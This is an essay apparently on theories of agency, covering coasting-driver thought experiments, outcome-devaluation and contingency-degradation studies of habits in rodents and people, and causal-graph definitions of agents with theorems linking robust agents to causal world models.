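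Alfred Mele, a defender of the standard theory, has used a standby intervener to argue against the guidance account of action. *The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter, 2023) describes Mele's version of the coasting driver, named Al. A demon is reading Al's mind and would paralyse him if he decided to steer or brake. Al is content to coast, so the demon does nothing. Mele concludes that Al's coasting is an action even though Al was never in a position to intervene, and that it is an action partly because of the desire or intention that causes it.

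Carter defends a view like Frankfurt's by rejecting all such stories about standby interveners. Frankfurt himself would find that hard to accept, since he invented them. Another reply avoids this difficulty by starting from Di Nucci's suggestion that the ability to intervene might consist in certain dispositions. The demon would then resemble Martin's electro-fink. Al is able to steer until the demon acts, just as the wire is live until the machine cuts the power. An experimenter who rolled a log into the road would set off the demon, see the car run straight into the log, and wrongly conclude that Al had never been guiding it.

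Mele's second version has no demon. Al is reckless and has decided to keep coasting no matter what happens. He isn't prepared to intervene, yet he is surely coasting on purpose. Carter answers that being prepared can mean being able, and that the reckless driver is still able to brake and might well brake if he saw his family standing in the road.

This saves the example but counts too many people as guiding the car. A passenger who could reach the handbrake or grab the wheel is also able to stop the car, but that doesn't make the coasting something the passenger is doing. The driver differs because he is responsible for the car or because he intends to coast, and neither is a matter of ability alone.

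Mele also argues that Al could not be satisfied with the car's speed and direction unless he had some desire or intention about them. Di Nucci replies that Al may intend only to get home. Coasting suits that intention, so he lets the car roll, and he need not also have formed an intention to coast. This is a good reply to the claim that every action needs its own matching intention. But Al still intends to get home, and the account seems to need something like that intention. Whether a bend in the road calls for a correction depends on where he is going, and a driver with no preference about where the car went would have nothing to correct.

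## A rat pressing a lever for food it no longer wants

A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets. Later, away from the lever, it eats some of the same pellets and then gets an injection that makes it sick. After that, it refuses to eat them. The experimenter then puts the rat back in front of the lever. If it presses much less than before, it apparently knew that pressing brings pellets and pressed because it wanted them. If it presses as often as before, it is working for food it would refuse to eat.

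This procedure is called outcome devaluation. Psychologists use it to separate goal-directed actions, which an animal performs because it expects and wants the result, from habits, which a familiar situation triggers whether or not the animal still wants the result. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, credit the standard version to Adams and Dickinson, who first reported the effect in 1981, using hungry rats and sucrose pellets.

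### Why the lever delivers nothing during the test

The rat gets no food during the test. If it did, even a rat that didn't know what pressing led to would soon press less, because it would keep getting pellets that disgusted it. Without pellets, the rat can't learn at the lever that they have become unpleasant, so it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are now disgusting.

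But any rat gradually stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food, and sickness might put it off pressing for other reasons. Experimenters therefore look for a difference in pressing between the rats that were made to dislike the food and a comparison group. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a design in which the comparison rats get the same pellets and the same injections, but on separate days, so they don't come to dislike the pellets.

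Outcome devaluation is a stricter test than adaptation to consequences. A rat that stopped pressing only after tasting several bad pellets would be adapting by trial and error, and it would fail the devaluation test because it gets no pellets to learn from. A rat that passes has used what it already knew about a result to decide whether to act, which is close to deliberation. The digger wasp's repeated routine can't support that conclusion, because each time the experimenter moves her cricket, she experiences again what happens when she leaves it outside.

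A rat can also fail because it hasn't learned what the food is worth. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which rats that weren't hungry learned to press a lever for a new food. He then made some of them hungry and tested them all without giving them any food for pressing. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But rats that had already tried the new food while hungry did adjust their pressing. Apparently, hunger doesn't make a rat work harder for a food until the rat has learned how good that food is when it is hungry. Someone who had run only the first half of the experiment might have concluded that rats press without regard to the result.

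### Food that comes whether or not the rat presses

The second interference, contingency degradation, changes the effect of pressing but leaves the food as attractive as before. The experimenter starts giving the rat food when it hasn't pressed, until pressing makes no difference to how much it gets. Balleine describes this as a test of sensitivity to the relationship between an action and its consequences.

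Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, use a standard measure of how much difference an action makes:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

Suppose a press brings food 60 per cent of the time and waiting never does. Then ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.6. If food also starts to come 60 per cent of the time without a press, ΔP falls to 0, and a rat that only wants the food gains nothing by pressing. Some experimenters make pressing reduce the chance of food, so that ΔP is negative.

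This is much like replacing a thermostat's heater with a cooler, since the same movement now has a different effect. But the rat usually experiences the new arrangement while it is being tested, so it could pass by trial and error.

Responses to the two interferences also seem to depend on partly different brain systems. According to *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making*, Balleine and Dickinson found in 1998 that damage to the insular cortex made animals less sensitive to devaluation but not to contingency degradation. Molinero and colleagues cite work on rats in which damage to hippocampal structures reduced sensitivity to contingency degradation but not to devaluation. An animal can therefore pass one test and fail the other, so an experimenter who ran only one could easily misjudge what the animal had lost.

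### The same press after longer training

In 1982 Adams reported that rats become insensitive to devaluation after enough training. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same in mice. They taught mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, holding each mouse's head still so that later studies could record from brain cells during the task. At first every press brought a drink. Later, drinks became available at unpredictable intervals, averaging 15 seconds for a day and then 30 seconds. Some of the 27 mice had two days on the 30-second schedule and the rest had seven.

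The experimenters devalued the drink by letting each mouse have as much as it wanted for 45 minutes, then counted its lever presses for 10 minutes with no reward. On another day, the mouse filled up on the other flavour instead. The briefly trained mice pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, while the mice with longer training pressed about equally on both days.

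The experimenters then delivered a drink every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait, so a mouse got the most drinks by not pressing. The mice with longer training pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. They still pressed more the next day, when no drinks came. When the experimenters suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, mice with long training became sensitive to both interferences again.

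Dickinson argued in 1985 that the amount of training does not matter in itself. He thought a well-trained animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much it earns. In his words, "the same activity can be either an action or a habit".

Suppose a rat gets a pellet for every tenth press. If it presses 40 times a minute instead of 10, it gets four pellets a minute instead of one. For a second rat, a pellet becomes available every 30 seconds on average and waits for the next press. If this rat presses at random moments, the same increase in pressing raises its pellets per minute only from about 1.7 to 1.9. By Dickinson's reasoning, the second rat should form a habit sooner, and Bouton reports that habits do develop faster on schedules based on time.

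Bouton's laboratory found that extensive practice does not always produce a habit. Rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once the pellets had been paired with sickness. In a simpler set-up, about 360 rewarded presses had been enough to create a habit.

In the experiment with the tone, about half the tones had brought no pellet. When the researchers made every tone bring at least one, the rats did form a habit, even though they had the same total number of rewarded presses as a group that still got no pellet on half the tones. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to their actions once they can predict the reward. But when the signal was a lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was predictable, and he can't fully explain why.

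### Attempts to reproduce the effect of long training

Other experiments on rats have given mixed results. Rescorla and Colwill published a contrary finding in 1985, *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed for alcohol for 50 sessions, and later for at least 100. Both times, they pressed less just after drinking alcohol than just after drinking sucrose. This fits Dickinson's explanation, because their rewards depended on the number of presses. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* also reports no evidence of habit in rats that practised a sequence of five responses, including rats that practised twice a day.

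*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports the opposite pattern. Rats ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions of training but responded to it after 16. Two sessions are hardly enough to form a habit, so animals must sometimes fail the test for another reason. Perhaps these rats had not yet learned what the lever delivered.

Long training can also affect how much a rat values the food, because a heavily trained rat has eaten a great many pellets while hungry. In one series of experiments, this experience explained why such rats kept pressing after they had eaten a few pellets on a full stomach. The extra practice at the lever did not explain it. The rats pressed less after they had eaten pellets on a full stomach more times.

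For these reasons, it helps to have positive evidence of a habit as well as a failed devaluation test. *Stimulus control of habits* reports such evidence from rats with two levers, each rewarded during a different signal. The rats' pressing depended on the signal, as a triggered response should, and was also insensitive to devaluation.

The evidence in people is weaker. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for two snacks. Each person then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it appealing. When they returned to the keys, with no snacks on offer, the one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

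De Wit and colleagues then tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to show that longer training produces habits in people, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected one of the shock machines in front of the students and watched whether they still pressed the pedal that had prevented its shocks.

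Two of the other experiments closely followed Tricomi's. In the first, people in the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses and those in the one-day group 1,897, but devaluation affected both groups about equally. The second gave the same result with 51 people. In each experiment, the data favoured no training effect over a training effect by nearly four to one.

Two later replications also found no effect of longer training, but most participants in both groups had barely adjusted to devaluation. The researchers concluded that the task created habits so readily that one day of training was enough.

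Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation*. They suspect that many of these participants still wanted the snack, since they could save it for later. If so, their pressing was goal-directed, and the experimenters had failed to devalue the goal. An experimenter watching a cat at a mousehole can easily make a similar mistake about what the cat is waiting for.

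Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money as the reward. Their 107 students earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars that added to their pay, then learned that one of the two would now reduce it. Longer training again did not make people less sensitive to the change. In a statistical grouping, 40 of the 52 people trained for three days were among those who adjusted most, compared with 31 of the 55 trained for one day.

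People who rated the devalued prize as less unpleasant also tended to adjust less, as the researchers expected. But the correlation was only 0.32, and it was 0.20 and 0.28 in the data from the two earlier replications, so weak devaluation probably explains only part of the difference between people. A warning that gold now costs money makes the devaluation clearer, but it also gives participants an obvious reason to think before they press, which may hide a habit they would otherwise have shown.

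Contingency degradation has not worked better. In the first of Molinero and colleagues' three experiments, 50 students practised one response four times as much as another over three days. The experimenters then changed the odds so that responding brought coins 60 per cent of the time and waiting brought them 90 per cent of the time. The students made the heavily practised response in 38 per cent of the available one-second periods and the other in 36 per cent, which was not a reliable difference. Extra practice had no overall effect in the other two experiments either.

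Researchers have had more success by looking at people's fastest responses. Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, taught people which key to press for each position in a simple maze, over 200 or 600 trials, and then taught them a second set of rules in which two of the keys were swapped. Later they mixed the two sets and let people correct themselves. In roughly the first second and a half, the 600-trial group's errors were more biased towards the rules they had practised most than the 200-trial group's were. By two to three seconds this difference had largely disappeared. There was a similar difference between fast and slow reaching movements.

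Still, pressing the old key after the rules change may not be the same as working for food one no longer wants. *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, published in August 2026, found that time pressure gave different results in the two kinds of task. So the switch from action to habit is reasonably well supported in rodents under some reward schedules, but nobody has yet reliably shown that long training makes people fail the test that rodents fail.

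### Knowing and wanting

De Wit and colleagues explain that devaluation should directly affect an action only if the animal knows that the action produces the result and can judge the result by its current needs. These conditions closely resemble the belief and desire that cause an action on the standard theory. In *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (2017), Blaisdell also discusses beliefs and desires under the heading of agency. A philosopher who accepts the standard theory but doesn't share Davidson's view that belief requires language therefore has good grounds to say that a rat that passes the devaluation test was pressing the lever for a reason.

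There is also more reason to attribute beliefs and desires to the rat than to Dennett's lectern, because doing so yields a new prediction. The lever has never given the rat a pellet it disliked, so its record of presses and rewards gives no reason to expect it to stop. But if the rat presses because it wants pellets, it should press less once it no longer wants them. The same change of desire also explains a quite different behaviour, which is that the rat leaves pellets in the dish. This goes some way towards meeting Bennett's unity condition.

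### A program that passes with two numbers

The triviality objection returns here, because very simple programs can pass the devaluation test too. A program fails the test if it keeps only a single score for pressing, which rises whenever a press is rewarded. After training, the score is 0.9. If the pellets become disgusting while the program is away from the lever, the score stays at 0.9 and the program keeps pressing, like a rat acting out of habit.

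A second program stores two numbers, a 0.9 probability that pressing brings a pellet and a value of 1 for the pellet. Their product, 0.9, is higher than the 0 it assigns to doing nothing, so it presses. When the pellet's value changes to −1, the product becomes −0.9 and the program stops without needing another press.

Researchers use more elaborate programs of this general kind to model animals. In *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, a simulated animal trained for 25 sessions pressed less after the value of its food changed from 1 to −1. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes the same kind of test on a simulated agent after moderate and after extensive training.

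One reply is to accept that the two-number program is a minimal agent. It deliberates, if only between pressing and doing nothing, and that is close to what *Agency as a functional kind* requires. The usual objection to calling a thermostat an agent is that it can't take account of what its actions lead to, and that objection doesn't apply to the program.

Barandiaran and colleagues could point to a difference between the rat and a program that simulates it. In the simulation, a programmer sets the food's value to −1. The rat dislikes the pellets because they seem to have made it sick, and being sick is bad for the rat whatever the experimenter thinks. On this view, the rat is an agent because it has needs, and its response to devaluation is good evidence that those needs govern what it does. The program has no needs, so passing more tests would not make it an agent.

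Those who want to keep a purely behavioural test can require a process to adjust to both interferences, which rules out both the thermostat and the one-score program. A thermostat passes something very like devaluation. If someone turns its dial from 20°C down to 10°C, it stops heating the room at once, though it has never had a bad experience of warmth. But it fails if someone replaces its heater with a cooler. If the one-score program also keeps a score for waiting, it can learn from free food that pressing is pointless, but it still ignores devaluation.

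A two-number program that updated its probabilities would still pass both tests, so the objection still holds in a weaker form. To tell the rat from such a program, the experimenter would have to vary the problem more widely, with new foods, new actions and new connections between them. A rat can cope with many such changes, while the program represents only one lever and one kind of pellet.

### Whether a habit is still the agent's own act

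A woman sets out on a Saturday to visit a friend and drives to her office out of habit instead. She doesn't want to be there, so her driving fails a kind of devaluation test. But she steered, braked and watched the traffic the whole way, and it would be strange to say she did nothing. Excluding habitual acts from agency would exclude much of what people do each day.

Several findings support the view that habits can belong to the agent. Bouton notes that habits leave attention free for other things, so they often serve a person's aims even when she isn't thinking about those aims. Pianists, for example, practise for years so that they can play without thinking about each note. People also catch their slips, much as Frankfurt's coasting driver is ready to intervene. In Oh and Collins's experiment, participants' final responses were more accurate than their first ones, and those with more training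 were just as accurate as the others.

Habits also don't seem to erase what an animal knows. Bouton reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual response goal-directed again. Even while the habit lasts, the rat would refuse a pellet if someone offered it one. It acts on its dislike of the pellets at the food dish but not at the lever, so its lever pressing alone doesn't show that it isn't an agent.

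The rat's pressing differs from the widening of a person's pupils in the dark because pupils never come under direct control, while the rat began pressing to get food and can come to do so again. This is a reply to a critic who accepts everything above but says that the pressing, like the widening of pupils, is not an act.

The woman's car trip counts as an action on Davidson's view, because she meant to drive and to turn left at the lights, though she did not mean to go to the office. It is much less clear what the rat means to do when it presses the lever for a pellet it won't eat. Perhaps it means only to press the lever, but the devaluation test can't show that, because the experimenters changed the value of the pellets, not of pressing.

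## A mouse on ice and the formal causal definition of an agent

A mouse stands on the middle square of a row of three, with cheese on either the left or the right square. The mouse can set off in either direction, but the floor is icy and it sometimes slides to the opposite side. Kenton and colleagues use this example to formalize their idea that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

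That idea already excludes the stone in the pipe and the ordinary thermostat, but it doesn't give an experimenter a way to find out what a system's policy responds to or what the system's goal is. The mathematics should provide one.

### The mouse's best choice

The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. A mouse that goes right can get the cheese by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is

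0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse should go right.

If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25, because setting off left then gives it the best chance of ending up on the right.

| p | q | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best choice |
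|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

The last row can mislead experimenters. If both the ice and the cheese change, a perfectly adaptable mouse still goes right, and so does a clockwork mouse that can only go right. A small change can also mislead. If q drops from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still succeeds 55 per cent of the time, so the mouse has no reason to switch. An unchanged output therefore proves nothing unless the experimenter knows that the change should have reversed the best choice.

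### Ordinary variables and mechanisms

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and arrows for direct causes. An arrow runs from A to B if changing A while holding the other variables fixed would change B. In the mouse's world, one arrow runs from its choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

The clockwork mouse has the same graph, because its movements also determine where it ends up and whether it reaches the cheese. To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism is the slipperiness p for the mouse's position, q for the cheese, and the mouse's policy for its choice.

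They then allow arrows between mechanisms. If changing q changes the mouse's policy, an arrow runs from q to the policy, but the clockwork mouse has no such arrow.

This arrow points the opposite way from the ordinary ones, because the mouse chooses before it reaches the cheese. Kenton and colleagues compare it with an earlier description of agents as "ways for the future to influence the past". Nothing travels back in time, because the mouse has already learned where the cheese tends to be.

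Researchers who work out causes from data often assume that mechanisms don't respond to one another. The way altitude affects air temperature, for example, is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Kenton and colleagues treat an agent as an exception, because its policy depends on how other mechanisms work.

The distinction also separates two ways of moving the cheese. In this hypothetical experiment, the mouse runs the same course hundreds of times and can learn only from earlier runs. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese for a single run, she changes an ordinary variable, and the mouse finds out too late to respond. Moving it for every run from then on changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn to go the other way. Only a failure to adapt to the lasting change counts against calling the mouse an agent. To measure the mouse's policy, the experimenter has to wait until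 its behaviour settles and then watch many runs.

### Finding the decision and the goal

An experimenter doesn't have to know beforehand which variable is a decision or what the goal is. Kenton and colleagues describe a procedure that finds both:

1. Take each pair of variables, including the mechanisms. Hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair, and draw an arrow to the other if it responds.
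2. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut the variables off from their effects and see whether the response survives.
3. Use the results to label the decisions and goals, and to group them into agents.

The mouse's world has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, so there are 30 possible arrows to check. The mouse's policy responds to both the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese. But the mouse presumably cares which square it stands on only as a way of getting cheese, and the cutting step is meant to show this.

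Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to give the mouse cheese, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats, and once the mouse has learned this, it has no reason to respond to the ice. So its position was only a means of getting cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph that could be cut off in the same way, so the mouse's response to the location of the cheese counts as a response to something it wants for its own sake.

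The experimenter also has to stop the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up, perhaps by carrying it to a random square whichever way it sets off. This is like giving a rat food whether or not it presses the lever. A mouse that was choosing its direction to get the cheese now has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves. If it still changes direction to head for the cheese, the cause must be something other than the results of its choice, such as an automatic response to the smell.

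A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to the mechanism of a goal, which is something wanted for its own sake, and stops responding when the variable has no effects. Decisions and goals connected in this way belong to the same agent.

The cutting step handles the thermostat with the extra rule better than the one-sentence definition does. That device reverses its settings if the room has cooled for half an hour while its switch was closed. Suppose someone disconnects the switch and cools the room by other means. The device will still reverse its settings even though neither setting now has any effect, so the procedure doesn't count the switch as a decision.

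An engineer could fix this by making the device compare what happens with the switch open and with it closed before it reverses anything. The triviality objection would then apply again, but to a device that keeps track of what its own switch does.

### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels every decision, goal and agent correctly if certain assumptions hold. One is that every agent responds to every change with the best available policy, given what the other agents are doing. This requires each agent to be aware of the change. Another is that agents never switch between equally good policies for no reason, an assumption that a mouse might not meet.

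The experimenter must also be able to make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way she likes. For the ice, that includes making the mouse always slide to the side it didn't choose, or always land on the left.

The theorem also assumes that only decisions respond in the way the procedure tests for, and much of the proof depends on this assumption. The theorem therefore provides no argument against the view that a sophisticated enough thermostat could respond this way without deciding anything.

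Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that under weaker conditions the procedure will still find a decision, but may also label as decisions some things that are not. The weaker conditions are that the graph includes the goal or something on the way to it, that the goal matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and that the experimenter can make some change that alters the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Most animal experiments could meet only these weaker conditions at best, so a negative result from one would be more informative than a positive result.

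The remaining assumption concerns how goals relate to agents, and Kenton and colleagues give two examples in which it fails. In the first, a person and a robot pursue the same goal, which the robot has to infer by watching the person. The procedure attributes all their decisions to a single agent. In the second, one person's choice affects only someone else's payoff. She may still gain from her policy because the other person adjusts to it, as when people are generous to someone known for generosity. But her payoff isn't downstream of her own choice in the graph, so the procedure treats her choice as a chance event. Kenton and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

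### A policy that no longer changes

A computer program could take the place of the mouse. During training it tries both directions, receives a reward when it reaches the cheese, and gradually learns to go right. Its developers then switch off the learning and keep the policy. If the cheese later moves to the left, the program will still go right and succeed in only 30 per cent of runs.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained policy of this kind is generally not an agent, while the training process is. If the cheese had been on the left from the start, training would have produced a policy that goes left.

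A frozen policy can look more adaptable than it is. Suppose the program can see the cheese and was trained to head for it wherever it appears. The program changes direction whenever someone moves the cheese, and succeeds 75 per cent of the time, but its policy is still "head for the cheese". If the ice changes so that p = 0.25, it will keep heading for the cheese and reach it in only a quarter of its runs. A mouse that was still learning would start heading away from the cheese, and would reach it in three quarters of its runs.

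A program with a memory is a less clear case. Training might have taught it to reverse direction after a run of failures, so it would cope with the changed ice even though the developers have frozen everything that training adjusted. Like the thermostat with the extra rule, it can be described as changing its policy or as following a single, more complicated one, and whether it counts as an agent depends on which description someone chooses.

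Kenton and colleagues accept that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but they argue that identifying goal-directed behaviour often requires it. For example, a program that only goes right seems to have no goal until one learns that the process that produced it rewarded finding cheese.

### One agent or two

Some learning programs have two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic aims to make its estimates match the actual rewards.

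Suppose the critic estimates 3 for going left and 5 for going right, so the actor goes right. Then the world changes so that going right brings only 1. If the experimenter holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor still goes right, because it responds only to the estimates. If she lets the critic learn, the estimate for going right falls to 1, and the actor goes left.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure therefore finds two agents, an actor whose goal is a high estimate and a critic whose goal is an accurate one. If the experimenter leaves the critic's estimates and aim out of the graph and records only actions, their results and rewards, the same procedure finds one agent, whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate but the second less detailed.

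Mixing the two gives a wrong description. Treating the critic as an agent and the actor as a mechanism seems to imply that the system isn't trying to affect the world, since the critic's only objective is to be accurate. The researcher Paul Christiano used this example to question whether such graphs could reveal what a system is trying to do. Kenton and colleagues answer that their procedure would not have produced the misleading graph.

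Kenton and colleagues also use mechanisms to correct some earlier work on recommendation systems, which choose what to show someone. One proposal was to reward such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the person's original tastes, instead of for actual clicks. This was supposed to remove any incentive to change the person's opinions. But if developers build the model from records of past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations will change the predictions, and therefore the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people, and Kenton and colleagues treat such adaptation as what distinguishes influencing something on purpose from merely happening to influence it.

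Even the labels "decision" and "goal" depend on what the graph includes. For example, someone draws a blueprint for a thermometer, and a factory builds the thermometer, which then gives correct or incorrect readings. If the graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the goal is to produce a certain kind of thermometer.

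In a comment on the paper, Kenton writes that he expects a less detailed graph to lead to the same conclusion about whether any agent is present, but not about how many agents there are or which variables are decisions. He adds that he has no results to support this. If he is right, the test can still be used to find whether an agent is present, which matters most for telling agents from other processes, even though some details depend on the observer.

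### Whether a reflex has a policy

Before the procedure can begin, someone has to sort the world into ordinary variables and mechanisms. This is easy in a simulation, because the programmer has separate settings for the ice and the cheese. Critics of the paper have asked how anyone could do it for a living body. They ask whether the spinal cord has a policy when a tap below the knee makes the leg kick. They also ask whether anything in an ant joining a battle represents saving its queen, and how accurate that representation would have to be. They suspect that such questions have no right answers, and conclude that the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

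One of Kenton's co-authors has replied that the knee reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. In his view, the reflex therefore reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He says the same about the ant.

This reply implies that inherited agency is as common among body parts as it is among doorways and spoons. Ribs, which nobody thinks are agents, would also have had a different shape if people had evolved in a different world.

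The same co-author has a more promising idea, though he calls his thoughts on it half-developed. He would like to pick out "proper agents", whose agency isn't just inherited from the evolution, design or training that made them. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Their ability to learn comes from evolution, but the particular things they learn do not. An ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. Replacing a thermostat's heater with a cooler tests for this kind of agency.

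He also points out that repetition can provide the division into variables and mechanisms. Suppose a gambler repeatedly picks a slot machine and collects any winnings. Her policy in the second round depends on what she chose and won in the first, and what she won depends on the machine's odds. If we leave the first round's choice and winnings out of the graph, an arrow remains from the odds to her policy. Someone who knew only the choices and winnings would therefore have a natural way to add the mechanisms.

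This works best when a policy changes slowly. A critic has objected that people can change a policy after a single event, even in the middle of an activity. A gambler might walk out halfway through a game because she notices a magnet under the table. One could divide her evening into shorter rounds, but her policy may still change partway through a round of any length.

Another objection is that if nobody can change or observe a mechanism except through the variable it governs, the modeller may have made it up. Kenton and colleagues largely avoid this by requiring that experimenters know how to measure and set every mechanism they include, so their procedure doesn't apply where nobody knows how to do that. They claim only that one could carry out the experiment in principle, under their assumptions. That is still useful, because people who disagree about whether something is an agent can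 say which result would show them to be wrong.

### Adaptation by degrees

The procedure gives a yes-or-no answer for each variable, so a mouse that adapts in five runs gets the same label as one that needs five thousand. Several of the people behind the definition later moved away from this yes-or-no labelling. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including Everitt and Richens, argue that adaptation and agency both come in degrees. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take thousands of generations to evolve thicker fur. They borrow Dennett's ranking of creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning, or by learning from others.

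An experimenter could measure how fast a system adapts by making changes that last for different lengths of time. She could also measure how well it does after each change, how many kinds of change it copes with, and how many different goals it can take on. A reflex doesn't need a special category under these measures, because it can be described as adapting extremely slowly, through evolution, and not at all within a lifetime.

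MacDermott and colleagues add several other dimensions, including how many options a system has and how consistently it pursues a long-term goal. They consider a human more of an agent than a fish, and a fish more of an agent than a thermostat. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, pursues its goal more consistently than people do but has far fewer options. They don't say how to combine the dimensions into a single score, and there may be no good way to do it.

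They keep the idea that agency depends on the choice of variables. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn because he wants green grass, and he would water less if someone replaced the grass with a variety that needs less water. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he can still walk around his garden.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

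If a mouse copes with every change to the ice and the cheese, it seems it must know something about how they work. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They considered an agent that must respond well to a large range of changes in its surroundings, without practice in the changed world. Someone tells the agent what has changed, and it then chooses a policy.

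*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives an informal argument for expecting such a result. To keep getting the outcome it wants after any disturbance, an agent must know how that outcome depends on its immediate causes. But a disturbance could also affect the causes of those causes, so the agent must know about them too, and so on back through everything that influences the outcome.

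*Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose treatment A helps only patients who have a certain infection, and treatment B helps just as much, but only patients who don't have it. A doctor has to choose without examining the patient. The doctor knows the probability r that the patient has the infection, but nobody else does. At first the doctor gives A, so an observer can tell that r is more than one half.

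The experimenter now tells the doctor that a nurse has already cured the infection in a randomly chosen share m of the patients who had it. The probability that a patient is infected is then (1 − m) × r. The experimenter raises the stated value of m until the doctor switches to B, which a good doctor does when this probability falls to one half. If the doctor switches at m = 0.375, then 0.625 × r = 0.5, so the experimenter learns just from watching when the doctor switches that the infection rate r is 0.8.

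The same method can reveal what causes what. The experimenter could tell the doctor that a drug has lowered every patient's temperature. If the doctor still switches treatments at the same point, the doctor isn't treating fever as a cause of the infection.

Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all environments, one can recover the whole causal graph of everything that influences the agent's goal, together with the probabilities, by asking enough questions of this kind. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how widely the results vary but not their average.

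Their theorem also covers agents that make mistakes. Let δ be the largest gap between an agent's expected result and the best possible one. The model recovered from the agent's choices then contains errors, and for small δ the limit on these errors grows in proportion to δ. The model may also lack weak causal connections. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to respond well to such changes.

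This is much stronger than the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result from cybernetics. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows only that at least one optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A thermostat comes close to doing that without any model of how heaters work, yet people often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

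The new theorem helps explain why coping with many kinds of interference is better evidence of agency than coping with one. The thermostat with the extra rule copes with one change, and we can learn almost nothing about how rooms work from its behaviour. A controller that coped with every change to the heater, the windows and the weather would have to hold a great deal of information about all three.

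The theorem shows that one can work out a causal model from the agent's policies, but not that the agent deliberates or has anything like a map in its head. A table listing the right treatment for every possible change would contain the same information, and a doctor who only looked up the answers would satisfy the theorem as well as one who thought about infections. That doctor wouldn't need to know how the infection works, though whoever wrote the table must have known.

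The 2024 theorem doesn't strictly apply to the mouse either. It covers only decisions that don't affect the rest of the environment, such as a forecast or a diagnosis, and the mouse's choice affects its position. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this restriction. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, then proved the result for agents whose actions change their surroundings.

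An agent can do easier tasks with a less complete model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem and shows that the best possible agent need not learn how its actions change the state of the world if its goals concern only immediate results. So even perfect success at simple tasks is poor evidence that an agent has a world model.

### An account that ignores how a system was made

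Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define a system as an agent if someone could consistently describe its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as sensible actions. Like Kenton and colleagues, they took inspiration from Dennett's intentional stance, but their definition doesn't depend on how the system would respond if the world were different.

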